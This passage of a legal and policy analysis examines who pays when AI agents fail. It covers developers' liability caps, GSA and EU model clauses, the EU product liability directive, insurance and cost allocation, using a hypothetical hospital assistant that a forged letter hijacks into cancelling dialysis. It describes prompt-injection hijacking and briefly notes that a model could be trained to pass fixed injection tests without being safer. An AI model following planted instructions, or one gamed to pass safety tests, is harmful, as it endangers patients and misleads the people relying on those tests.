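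The exclusion makes little difference when the cap is $250,000, because the hospital's direct costs far exceed that. It matters with a $3 million cap under terms like Anthropic's, which keep the exclusion even after a security failure. If an arbitrator treated the $2.5 million settlement as indirect, a hospital with those terms could recover only the other $2.5 million. A buyer that negotiates a higher cap should therefore also list the costs that count towards it, including patient notices, investigations and settlements.

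OpenAI's liability cap does not apply if the company was grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless, or acted wrongly on purpose. ConductAtlas shows that the January 2026 edition keeps this exception. An ordinary mistake, such as a badly configured database, might not count as gross negligence. Some national or state laws also stop companies from limiting certain kinds of liability, whatever their contracts say.

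Even a $100 million cap might be worth nothing after a prompt injection attack. A cap limits damages for a broken promise, and the developer may be liable for none if it never promised that its model would resist planted instructions. If a forged letter caused the hospital's loss while OpenAI's servers worked as promised, the hospital might recover nothing under the contract. The hospital therefore needs a promise about the model's behaviour as well as a higher cap.

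### Why suppliers insist on caps

Caps on liability are usually defended first as a way to keep prices down. Without a cap, a developer that earns $250,000 from a hospital would take on a risk many times larger than that revenue, and the risk depends heavily on what the hospital connects to the model. Anthropic's customers agree that the limits are "an essential basis of the bargain", which implies that the price would be higher without them.

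Failures can also hit many customers at once. If one flaw cost each of 10,000 business customers $5 million, the total would be $50 billion. A supplier can cover a few customers' losses by charging every customer slightly more, but this doesn't work if they all suffer the same loss in the same week.

These are good reasons for some cap, but they don't justify a cap of one year's fees for every kind of failure. When an intruder copies records from the developer's own servers, the developer chose the protections and the customer could not inspect them properly. A super-cap for that case, with the ordinary cap for losses that depend on the customer's permissions, would match liability much more closely to what each side controls. The developer would still know the most it could owe.

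### What reaches the hospital

Most hospitals buy from an application vendor, so the developer often makes its promises to the vendor rather than the hospital. If a customer uses Claude through another company's platform, that platform's terms apply instead of Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?*. A hospital that uses Claude this way may not hear from anyone within 48 hours.

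Some vendors pass the developer's terms on word for word. *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts*, an entry in Law Insider's contract database, records a clause in three software agreements that binds the vendor's customer to "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic can change those terms 30 days after posting an update, so the customer's obligations may change without notice from the vendor. The customer may also take on the duties of an Anthropic customer without clearly gaining the same rights.

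BRYTER's *Addendum Claude* (2026) is more transparent. The German software company drafted it for customers of a product that can run on Claude. The addendum names the model's developer and adds specific data protection terms to BRYTER's own agreement, so customers can at least see who else is involved and what changes when they turn the feature on.

A vendor may also promise a hospital more than the developer has promised the vendor. This helps the vendor win customers, but it can leave a gap that the vendor is unable to pay for. Suppose a vendor has 100 hospital customers that each pay it $250,000 a year, for total revenue of $25 million. It pays the developer $2 million a year and offers every hospital a $3 million cap for data breaches. A break-in at the developer then costs 20 of the hospitals at least $3 million each:

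| Amount | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor owes the hospitals | 20 × $3 million | $60 million |
| Vendor can recover from the developer | one year's fees | $2 million |
| Vendor must find elsewhere | $60 million − $2 million | $58 million |

The shortfall is more than two years of the vendor's revenue. Unless the vendor has insurance or large reserves, it may go bankrupt, and each hospital would then get far less than the $3 million its contract promised. Before giving up anything in exchange for a high cap, a hospital should therefore ask what the vendor can recover from its suppliers and how it would pay the rest.

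Anthropic and OpenAI accept responsibility for subcontractors that handle personal data, but again only up to the ordinary liability cap. Customers have 15 days to object to a new subcontractor under Anthropic's terms and 30 days under OpenAI's. If OpenAI and the customer can't resolve an objection, either can end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds the unused fees. A hospital that buys through a vendor probably has no right to object unless the vendor offers one, and even then the vendor would have to pass on the developer's notice in time.

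Large buyers can avoid many of these gaps by writing the terms themselves, as OpenAI does when it buys professional services. Its *Professional services security measures* (2026) require subcontractors to protect every system that handles confidential data and to appoint qualified people to run their security programme. A small hospital can ask OpenAI for similar terms but can't insist on them.

### The terms federal agencies got

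The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for American federal agencies, approved its own version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026. It is a rare public example of terms that a large buyer obtained. The main differences from the May 2025 standard agreement are these:

| Subject | Standard agreement | Federal version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer indemnifies OpenAI | yes, for its applications and content | no |
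| Disputes | private arbitration | the government's own procedure |
| OpenAI materially reduces the service | customer gets notice and may leave | needs the government's consent |
| OpenAI suspends the service | for legal reasons, security emergencies or broken rules | for legal reasons or security emergencies; disputes over broken rules follow the government's procedure |
| Liability cap | fees paid in 12 months | the same, except for injury or death through negligence, and fraud |

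The exception for injury and death is valuable to any organisation whose AI agent could hurt someone, such as a hospital or a water company. But the cap still applies to an ordinary data breach, and the federal version contains no specific promise about prompt injection. Agencies also promise that their applications won't lead to claims against OpenAI, which partly offsets what they gained when the indemnity was removed.

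The government's size explains only part of this result. According to the agreement, the parties changed several terms because the standard ones conflicted with procurement law. A private hospital can't cite such a law, so it would probably get less favorable terms even if it spent as much.

The federal version also gives customers extra security work. In the environment that meets the government's cloud security rules, an agency that builds a chat application must restrict it by topic or base its answers on trusted documents. People must review any code the model writes before the agency uses it. Restricting an assistant to trusted documents protects well against planted instructions, but a hospital can't treat every letter from another clinic as trusted.

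### A model clause for government purchases

GSA has since issued its own contract clause for language models. It published a draft in March 2026 and substantially revised it in June after strong criticism from industry (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The final clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). GSA issued it ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so it may change again.

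The June draft went well beyond the standard terms. As Pullin and colleagues describe it, contractors would have to report incidents within 72 hours, send daily updates and preserve logs for 90 days. They would also have to give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing a model, and would normally have seven days to report a change that they found might raise safety concerns. They could not train their models on government data. People would have to be able to audit a record of how the model got from input to output, including the steps an agent took.

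GSA also tried to align linked contracts so that a vendor would owe the government roughly what its suppliers owed the vendor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) says the draft clause covered four supply-chain roles: the company that trains the model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapts it for a particular use and the one that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own companion clause, which the main contractor would have to include in its supplier agreements.

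This is a better design than letting each contract in the chain set its own terms, but it depends on suppliers agreeing to sign. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the duties would reach companies that are not party to the main contract. Pullin and colleagues point out that some of these companies may not know they are supporting federal work. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, called the requirement unworkable for developers of open-weight models. That objection is hard to answer, and it applies equally to the written agreements the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

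*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and the data company Palantir objected to other parts of the draft, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI. After the final version appeared, some commenters were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

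The draft also excluded models inside common commercial products such as word processors. It could therefore fail to cover an AI assistant in an office suite, even though EchoLeak and the mishandled confidential labels both affected such an assistant. A hospital that copies the clause should leave out that exclusion.

The European Union has model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The March 2025 edition of the full version turns the AI Act's requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity into promises to the buyer, who can enforce them without waiting for a regulator to act. The clauses are voluntary, however, and leave liability to the rest of the contract. If a hospital attached them to a supplier's standard terms, those terms could still limit what it can recover to a year's fees.

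### Clauses worth asking for

A private buyer can borrow from these models even if it can't get everything in them. DORA already requires some similar terms in EU banks' contracts. For other buyers, the following requests would fill the main gaps in the two developers' standard terms:

| Clause | Standard position | Useful request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injection testing | no specific promise | results for the finished product, with a new test for each model version |
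| Model changes | OpenAI gives notice if an update materially reduces functionality | 30 days' notice and early access to the new model |
| Logs | no fixed period for keeping them after an incident | complete logs of the agent's actions, preserved for at least 90 days after an incident |
| Audit | yearly, mainly on security and data protection | an extra audit after a serious incident, including the agent's behaviour |
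| Incident help | reasonable help after a data breach | named engineers and a deadline, even if a planted instruction was the cause |
| Suspension | mainly the supplier's right | the buyer may switch an agent off at once, without paying for the time it is off |

Notice of a new model is of little use to a buyer who can't try the model. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that GSA's final clause combines notice of model changes with access to the new model and testing by the buyer. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. For the hospital assistant, the vendor could run both the old and new models for 30 days while the hospital sends the same forged letters to both.

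A clause on prompt-injection testing needs to set a limit on successful attacks and a remedy if the model exceeds it. A supplier could promise, for example, that no more than two of 100 agreed attack scenarios will succeed within 15 attempts each. If a new version does worse, the hospital could keep the old one for a while or end the contract without a penalty. Suppliers should find these remedies easier to accept than unlimited damages. The scenarios would have to change regularly, or the supplier could train the model to pass the test without making it much safer.

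Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that its service is under attack, or that serving that customer would be illegal or would materially raise its costs. It accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses. Stopping a hijacked agent quickly is sensible, but a hospital that uses the agent to book appointments needs another way to book them while it is off.

The hospital itself also needs to be able to stop the agent. It can usually do so by withdrawing the agent's permissions, but it may still have to pay. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers generally can't cancel a minimum-spend commitment to OpenAI. A hospital that switches off an unsafe agent in March could therefore be paying for it until December, which gives its managers an incentive to switch it back on too soon.

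## Who pays for harm, and who should?

When an AI system fails, the organisation that deployed it loses money on things like investigators' fees and refunds. Patients, bank customers and people who live near a water main can lose far more, although they signed no contract with the supplier. A hospital trying to recover its losses from a vendor or developer mostly has to rely on its contract, which often caps recovery at a year's fees. That cap doesn't bind patients, who never agreed to it, but they need a law that makes someone liable to them.

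An injured person can usually sue for negligence or under product liability law. In a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and was careless. In a product liability claim, the maker of a defective product must pay for certain kinds of harm even if the maker was careful.

### Courts and the chatbot's promise

The deploying organisation is usually the easiest to sue, because the person harmed already knows who it is. Jake Moffatt, for example, booked Air Canada flights in November 2022 because the airline's chatbot said that passengers could claim a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, but it had to compensate him.

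In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Rivers said the airline's argument treated its chatbot as a "separate legal entity" and called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and tribunal fees.

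This was a small claims decision, and Air Canada defended itself badly, invoking its contract terms without supplying a copy. The chatbot's supplier was not a party, so the case doesn't show whether the airline could have recovered the money from the supplier. The ruling also concerns a false statement to a customer who reasonably relied on it. If an attacker hijacked a hospital's assistant, the hospital could argue that it had taken reasonable care, which Air Canada had failed to do.

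American courts have let some claims against suppliers go ahead. A mother sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss most of her suit. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether they were liable. Also in May 2025, a judge in California let older job applicants pursue a joint age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens applicants for employers. Neither case involved a hijacked system.

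### Software becomes a product

The EU has rewritten its product liability law with software in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, also uses, but a correction made the start date a day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

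Under the directive, software counts as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Suppose a forged letter makes the hypothetical hospital assistant cancel a patient's dialysis, and she becomes seriously ill. The application vendor is the manufacturer because it made the assistant. The model is a component, and its developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. But the developer avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the vendor's instructions. The developer would certainly try to prove this, since the vendor chose to let the assistant cancel treatment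 without asking anyone.

A hospital can become a manufacturer by building an assistant for its own use, putting its name on someone else's, or substantially modifying one and putting it into service. If it only uses the assistant, it is not a manufacturer, and the patient has to sue it under national rules on negligence or medical care, which the directive leaves in place.

Utilities may face more direct liability, because the directive treats water and electricity as products. If a hijacked agent put too much of a chemical into the water and people fell ill, the water company could be liable as a manufacturer even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully.

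### When is a hijacked assistant defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. A security vulnerability can be a defect, and if it is, an attacker's exploitation of it does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.

The vendor's best argument is that no one can build a language model that always resists planted instructions, so the public is not entitled to expect one. The patient can answer that she was entitled to expect that a stranger's letter could not cancel her dialysis, whatever technology the assistant used. Her argument seems stronger than the vendor's, because a simple confirmation step would have stopped the cancellation. It is weaker against the developer, whose model may have resisted attacks as well as any other on the market.

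Two defences look unpromising for suppliers. A warning does not make a dangerous product safe, so a supplier could not avoid liability simply by listing prompt injection in its documentation. Manufacturers can avoid liability if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but prompt injection is well known, even though it is hard to fix.

Suppliers of hosted software also remain liable for longer than makers of ordinary goods. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause was an update it controlled or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that replaced its model with one more likely to follow instructions planted in its input could therefore not avoid liability by pointing to the date of the original sale.

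### How a patient could prove it

The patient still has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Almost all the evidence is in the suppliers' logs, so the directive helps her in several ways:

| Difficulty | What the court does |
| --- | --- |
| The vendor has the logs | orders disclosure, if she has shown that her claim is plausible |
| The vendor doesn't hand them over | presumes that the product was defective |
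| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | presumes that it was defective |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of the technology's complexity | presumes the defect, the causal link or both, if she shows they are likely |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. But the European Parliament and Council specify in the recitals that a person suing over an AI system need not explain how the system's features make proof difficult. This considerably helps a patient who cannot tell whether her appointment was cancelled because of the model, the vendor's software or the hospital's settings.

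A missing log can also count against the supplier if the law required the product to keep one. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, but the hospital assistant is probably not one of them, so the evidence the patient needs might never have been recorded.

If both the vendor and the developer are liable, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either. Neither can use a contract or a national ceiling to reduce what it owes her. If her loss is €2 million and the vendor pays all of it, the vendor can then seek a share from the developer under national law, though the cap in their contract may limit that share. A small software company can agree in advance with a manufacturer using its software that the manufacturer won't pursue it for a share.

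### Whose losses count?

The directive compensates only people, not organisations, and only for certain kinds of harm. It would cover none of the documented leaks described earlier, as far as their public details show:

| Loss | Covered? | Other possible route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A patient's illness after an agent cancels her treatment | yes | negligence claim against the hospital |
| A family's flooded home after an agent bursts a water main | yes | claim against the utility |
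| Private files that a faulty app destroys | yes | contract |
| A patient's leaked diagnosis | not by itself | data protection law |
| Money that a bank's agent sends to a criminal | no | payment law or contract |
| A hospital's costs for investigators and patient letters | no | contract or insurance |

A leak might still qualify if it caused a medically recognised psychological illness, though a court would have to decide whether the defect caused the illness. For most leaked records, a European patient would claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to compensation, including for distress, from the hospital or from suppliers that process data for it. Suppliers are liable only if they broke their own duties under the GDPR or ignored the hospital's lawful instructions, so following a forged letter might not make a supplier liable.

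The directive gives bank customers less protection. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. It also notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries the agent causes, but not for lost money. The directive therefore does not cover the most likely harm from a hijacked payment agent.

### A late and uneven start

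EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are behind. With less than four months left, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, seven had taken only first steps and five had made no known public progress. Germany has since passed its law. Hausding (2026) reports in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* that the German parliament scheduled the vote for 8 October. The law explicitly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Nicolas expects that courts will have to clarify which software errors justify a claim.

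Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). A patient generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes a new law, she would have to rely mainly on the old one.

Even the finished laws will differ somewhat. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the defence for undiscoverable defects, and that Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier to show that proof is excessively difficult. Easing that test may conflict with the directive, which mostly forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

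The start date causes another problem for AI. An assistant first sold in 2025 remains under the old rules, which did not clearly cover software, unless someone substantially modifies the assistant. Replacing its model might count as a substantial modification if the change created a new hazard not covered in the original risk assessment. A routine update probably would not, so patients at two hospitals with nearly identical assistants could have different rights.

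The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October split among Parliament's centrist parties over AI liability. Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That reply is incomplete because the AI Act sets rules for companies but does not compensate anyone they harm. The new product liability rules give her side a better argument, though courts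 have hardly begun to test them.

### What will insurers cover?

Liability helps a patient only if the liable party can pay, and insurance for AI is becoming less certain. American Banker reports that since 1 January 2026 insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy terms for the American industry, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which typically cover injuries and property damage. A water company's policy could therefore exclude damage from a burst main if a language model caused it, even though the policy would cover the same damage caused by an engineer.

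The wording is optional, so each organisation has to check its own policy. Data breaches usually come under separate cyber insurance and medical injuries under malpractice insurance, and either policy may have its own exclusions.

Insurers have some reason to be nervous. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But few people used generative AI in 2021, so almost any later figure would look dramatic, and many of these suits probably have nothing to do with security.

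The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI tools since 2018, and in 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering specialised AI policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Such policies typically pay out when a tool performs worse than agreed or expected. They suit a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, but might not pay out for a single hijacking. A hospital should ask whether a policy covers harm caused by an agent that followed planted instructions.

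### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to make the party that can prevent an accident at the least cost pay for it, which gives that party a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm. The American Medical Association takes a similar position on clinical AI.

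An invented example shows why it can be hard to pick one party to pay for harm. Suppose 5,000 organisations run agents on the same model, and each has a 2% chance per year of a hijacking that does $1 million of harm, mostly to patients and customers. The expected harm is $20,000 a year per organisation, or $100 million in total. The developer can halve the chance of a hijacking by spending $10 million a year on training and filters. Each organisation can spend $3,000 a year on narrower permissions, which would reduce the harm from a hijacking by 60%.

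At a single hospital, the permission limit is obviously cheaper, at $3,000 against $10 million. But the developer's fix protects all 5,000 customers, so it costs only $2,000 for each. The results for everyone together are:

| Precautions | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Model fix only | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million |
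| Permission limits only | $40 million | $15 million | $55 million |
| Both | $20 million | $25 million | $45 million |

Using both precautions is cheapest, but making only one party liable may not lead to both being used. If only the hospitals and other customers pay for harm, they will narrow their permissions but won't fund the model fix. The fix costs $10 million and would save each customer another $4,000, so none will pay for it alone, and 5,000 organisations can't easily agree to share the bill. If only the developer pays for harm, it will fix the model, but its customers will have no financial reason to limit permissions unless the developer requires them to and can check that they do.

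Splitting the cost of harm in fixed shares is not much better. With the model fix in place, narrower permissions prevent $6,000 of harm at each hospital. A hospital that pays for half the harm therefore saves $3,000 by narrowing permissions, which is exactly what narrowing them costs. The developer also just breaks even on the model fix if it pays for half. With any other split, either the developer or the hospital would save money by skipping its precaution.

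A better rule makes each party pay for the harm that its missing precaution would have prevented. A hospital that skipped the permission limit would then save $3,000 but face an expected bill of $6,000. Courts can approximate this rule by asking whether each party took reasonable care, but they need evidence of what each one did. Even when everyone is careful, $20 million of harm remains. Victims would bear it under a pure negligence rule, while strict product liability makes suppliers pay for the part caused by defective products, a cost they can spread among customers through their prices.

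The example leaves out the application vendor, which may be able to take the precaution for less than either the developer or the hospital. If a vendor with 200 hospital customers spends $100,000 a year to build the permission limit into its product, the cost falls from $3,000 per hospital to $500. The real figures are unknown and will vary by product, but a precaution that one company can build once for hundreds of customers is usually worth considering first.

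### Control, information, money and bargaining power

Control, as well as cost, is a reason to choose one party over another, though the developer, the vendor and the hospital each have some control. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever has control and foresight, which in their setting is whoever builds the software around the model. They draw on earlier work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who would assign accountability by actual control, regardless of contract terms.

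Cobbe and her colleagues also describe an "accountability horizon", beyond which each company in the chain can see very little. The hospital knows its vendor but may not know which company runs the model, and the developer may not know that its model can cancel dialysis. So the party with the most control over a precaution often lacks the information to judge how much it matters. A liability rule can encourage these parties to share that information, because a company that may have to pay for harm to dialysis patients has a reason to find out whether its product affects any.

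People who are harmed need someone who can pay their claims, but ability to pay is a poor test of who was at fault. If a developer had to pay whenever a hospital carelessly gave a model too much access, simply because the developer was rich, hospitals would have less reason to be careful. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would protect patients more directly, provided insurers were willing to sell it.

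Bargaining power matters because companies can shift costs to one another after the law assigns liability. A large developer that becomes liable can raise its prices, restrict risky uses or require its customers to buy insurance. A small hospital that becomes liable can't make the developer accept a higher cap on its own liability. When it is unclear who could prevent harm most cheaply, Calabresi, in later work with Douglas Melamed, favoured putting the cost on the party that can most easily correct a wrong allocation by bargaining. In this market, that party is usually the supplier.

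### The hospital, the developer or both?

The best case for making the hospital pay is that it chose to use the agent, gave it permissions and owes its patients care. A patient who had to sue four companies to learn which one failed might also give up. One objection is that the hospital can't inspect or repair the model, but it can still keep an unreliable agent away from anything dangerous. For example, it can prevent the agent from cancelling dialysis. This reasoning is less convincing when a hidden flaw causes harm in a product that the hospital configured exactly as instructed. These arguments justify letting the patient claim from the hospital first, but not leaving the hospital with the whole cost.

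Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, argued for holding developers liable by comparison with an exploding phone charger, whose maker is plainly liable. Stanciuc also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a related idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The developer knows the model best and can improve it for every customer at once. If it pays nothing when the model fails, it has less reason to spend money on improvements that mainly protect others.

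However, a charger's maker designs the whole charger, while a model is closer to a part that other companies put into thousands of different products. The directive's component rule answers much of this objection. Also, developers that might otherwise refuse risky uses can charge more for the ones customers disclose. The objection remains strong for open-weight models, whose developers can't see who uses them.

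Joint liability lets an injured patient claim full damages from any liable party and leaves the companies to divide the bill. It suits AI because harm often results from a combination of failures that the patient can't investigate. It also protects the patient if the vendor goes bankrupt. Its main drawback is that a developer responsible for 10% of a €2 million injury might have to pay for all of it. But if the vendor responsible for the other €1.8 million can't pay, somebody has to bear that loss. Unlike the patient, the developer chose to do business with the vendor and could have required it to carry insurance.

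The directive's joint liability does not cover a hospital that only uses the product. If the hospital ignored the vendor's advice and gave the assistant far too much access, the vendor would still owe the patient full compensation for harm that a defect in the assistant helped to cause. The vendor could then seek a contribution from the hospital only if national law or their contract allowed it. This is good for the patient, but in a country with weak contribution rules, the vendor could end up paying for the hospital's carelessness as well as its own defect.
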